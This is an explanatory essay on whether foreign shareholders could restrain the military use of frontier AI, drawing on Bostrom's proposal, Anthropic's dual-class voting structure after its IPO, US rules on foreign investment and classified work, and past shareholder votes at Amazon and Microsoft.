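Foreign shareholders could use their votes before a war, if they had enough of them. Bostrom thought both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but he would let companies separate them. In his example, some shares carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while those with more votes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

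A few shares with extra votes can greatly reduce other shareholders' voting power. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which ten carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. A country with 200 ordinary shares would get 20% of the profits but only 200 of the 10,990 votes, or 1.8%.

Anthropic's foreign shareholders have even less chance of winning a vote. The founders together have about 61% of the votes, with 50.1% from their special share and, according to Financial Express, 1.6% each from ordinary shares. A foreign government that bought all of the roughly 980 million shares sold in the listing would have spent $81.3 billion and received roughly 6.5% of the votes. It still could not have chosen most of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust does that.

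The founders' control could end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the company holding the special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses. Ordinary shareholders would then have more power over general matters, but the trust would keep its share.

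Anthropic offered shares in the United States, Australia, Canada, some EU countries, Japan, Switzerland and Britain, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). Most of these are American allies. The company also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). People elsewhere may be able to buy the shares now that they trade on Nasdaq.

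Many foreign savers own shares through funds and never vote them. Bostrom cites research showing that three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the large companies of the S&P 500 index. If a Dutch teacher's pension is in one of their funds, the manager usually decides how to vote the fund's shares.

Not all foreign shareholders would want less military use. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was one of six companies that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal. TSMC has an interest in avoiding a war over Taiwan, and it might think better American military AI would help deter one.

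Even a majority of shareholders usually can't order a Delaware company to refuse a contract, because the directors run the business. Shareholders can replace directors or pass resolutions, but the resolutions are mostly advisory. When Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its AI safe and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' votes would also let them ignore shareholders who want fewer military sales.

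### Foreign votes or classified work

A foreign investor who wants a say in an American company's military work also faces two sets of US rules. The first covers investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. In companies with sensitive technology, it can also review a smaller stake if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a role in important decisions. A small investor who wants only the profits can usually avoid a review.

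The committee can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a fund belonging to the oil company Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed.

The second set of rules covers companies that need a security clearance to do classified work. They have to report foreign interests, including anyone abroad who owns 5% or more of their voting shares. Officials then assess whether a foreigner could influence the company in a way that might expose secrets or harm its classified contracts, even if the foreigner has never used that influence.

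The remedy depends on how much power the foreigner has:

- If the investor can't appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution keeping the investor away from classified information.
- If the investor has a board seat but not control, the company has to add security-cleared American directors and restrict what the investor's director can see and decide.
- If the investor controls the company, it can keep some directors under a stricter agreement, but the company may then need special permission to handle the most sensitive secrets. Otherwise the investor has to hand most of its voting rights to cleared American citizens, though it keeps the profits.

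Bostrom noted that these rules can cap foreign ownership and restrict foreigners' votes and access to information. This is a problem for his model because a foreign government with enough votes to change a military contract would probably have to give them up. Thousands of foreigners with a few shares each could keep their votes, since they have almost no influence.

A company could instead accept foreign directors and give up classified work. That would be harder to reverse than a restriction in its terms of service, so it might be a useful commitment for a developer that wanted to stay out of war. But the Pentagon could turn to a competitor, as it did after Anthropic's refusal, a weakness Bostrom recognised.

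The US government could also block foreign investment. In February 2025, Trump directed officials to use CFIUS and other powers to restrict Chinese investment in American technology. Bostrom's model includes shareholders from rival states, so that part of it would require the US to reverse this policy.

### Gulf funds and Chinese money

The Gulf states are the closest current example of foreign governments investing in frontier AI. They hold stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, as did Abu Dhabi's MGX in February 2026. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff he now wanted Gulf investment, as long as it gave the investors no control. He conceded that Anthropic's hope of more money later could still give the funds some soft power.

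These governments have little reason to use such influence against the American military. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates host American bases and depend on the United States for protection. They also seem to want access to AI at least as much as profits. In November 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, which can run AI in the Gulf.

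Chinese investment in SpaceX offers a small test of Bostrom's argument about rivals. ProPublica reported in 2025 that SpaceX, then still private, had allowed Chinese investors to buy stakes through offshore companies. In 2022, Chinese military researchers published a paper calling for ways to disable or destroy SpaceX's Starlink satellites. This suggests that investments by a few rich citizens won't change how an army sees a military threat. Because the known investors were private and their stakes small, the case doesn't show how Beijing would treat a company in which it owned 20%.

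### What happened when shareholders voted

Shareholders have tried to influence how technology companies serve governments. At Amazon's meeting in May 2019, a proposal to stop selling facial recognition software to governments got 2.4% of the votes. A milder proposal, for an independent study of the software's effects on rights and privacy, got 27.5%. Both were mostly about police and immigration agencies. Microsoft was making headsets for the US Army in December 2022, when its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of being associated with weapons development.

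Shareholders came closest to restraining military use in a case involving Microsoft and Israel. In mid-2025, more than 60 Microsoft shareholders filed a proposal asking the company to examine how well it prevented customers from using its technology to violate human rights. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services in September.

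Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the Guardian's reporting had led the company to investigate, and employees had been protesting for months, so shareholders may not have been responsible for the refusal. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so the refusal may have done more to change the supplier than to limit the surveillance.

Norway's sovereign fund, which owned about 1.35% of Microsoft, voted in December 2025 for a proposal requesting a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

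Unlike a company that refuses alone, a large fund of this kind could ask nearly every big technology company to refuse the same military use, because it owns shares in them. But its wealth depends on those companies. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

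### What would show that foreign owners mattered

Good evidence that foreign owners had changed a company's decision about military use would include a record of what the company planned before they objected, and board minutes or emails showing that the directors changed the plan because of the owners rather than staff, journalists or a court. Such documents sometimes come out in lawsuits, as Amodei's emails with the Pentagon did. A researcher would then have to check whether the army got the same service from another supplier.

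Stock market indexes might provide another test. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of its military policy, which could raise foreign ownership. If several developers tightened their military terms after joining an index, while similar companies outside it did not, that would be some evidence of shareholder influence. But there are so few frontier developers that a single unusual company could produce this result.

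The effect on war would be much harder to establish. If a rival bought a large stake and then slowed its own AGI programme, that would support Bostrom's argument, especially if its officials had discussed the stake when deciding to slow down. If it kept building as fast as before, it might have bought the shares only to protect itself against losing the race.
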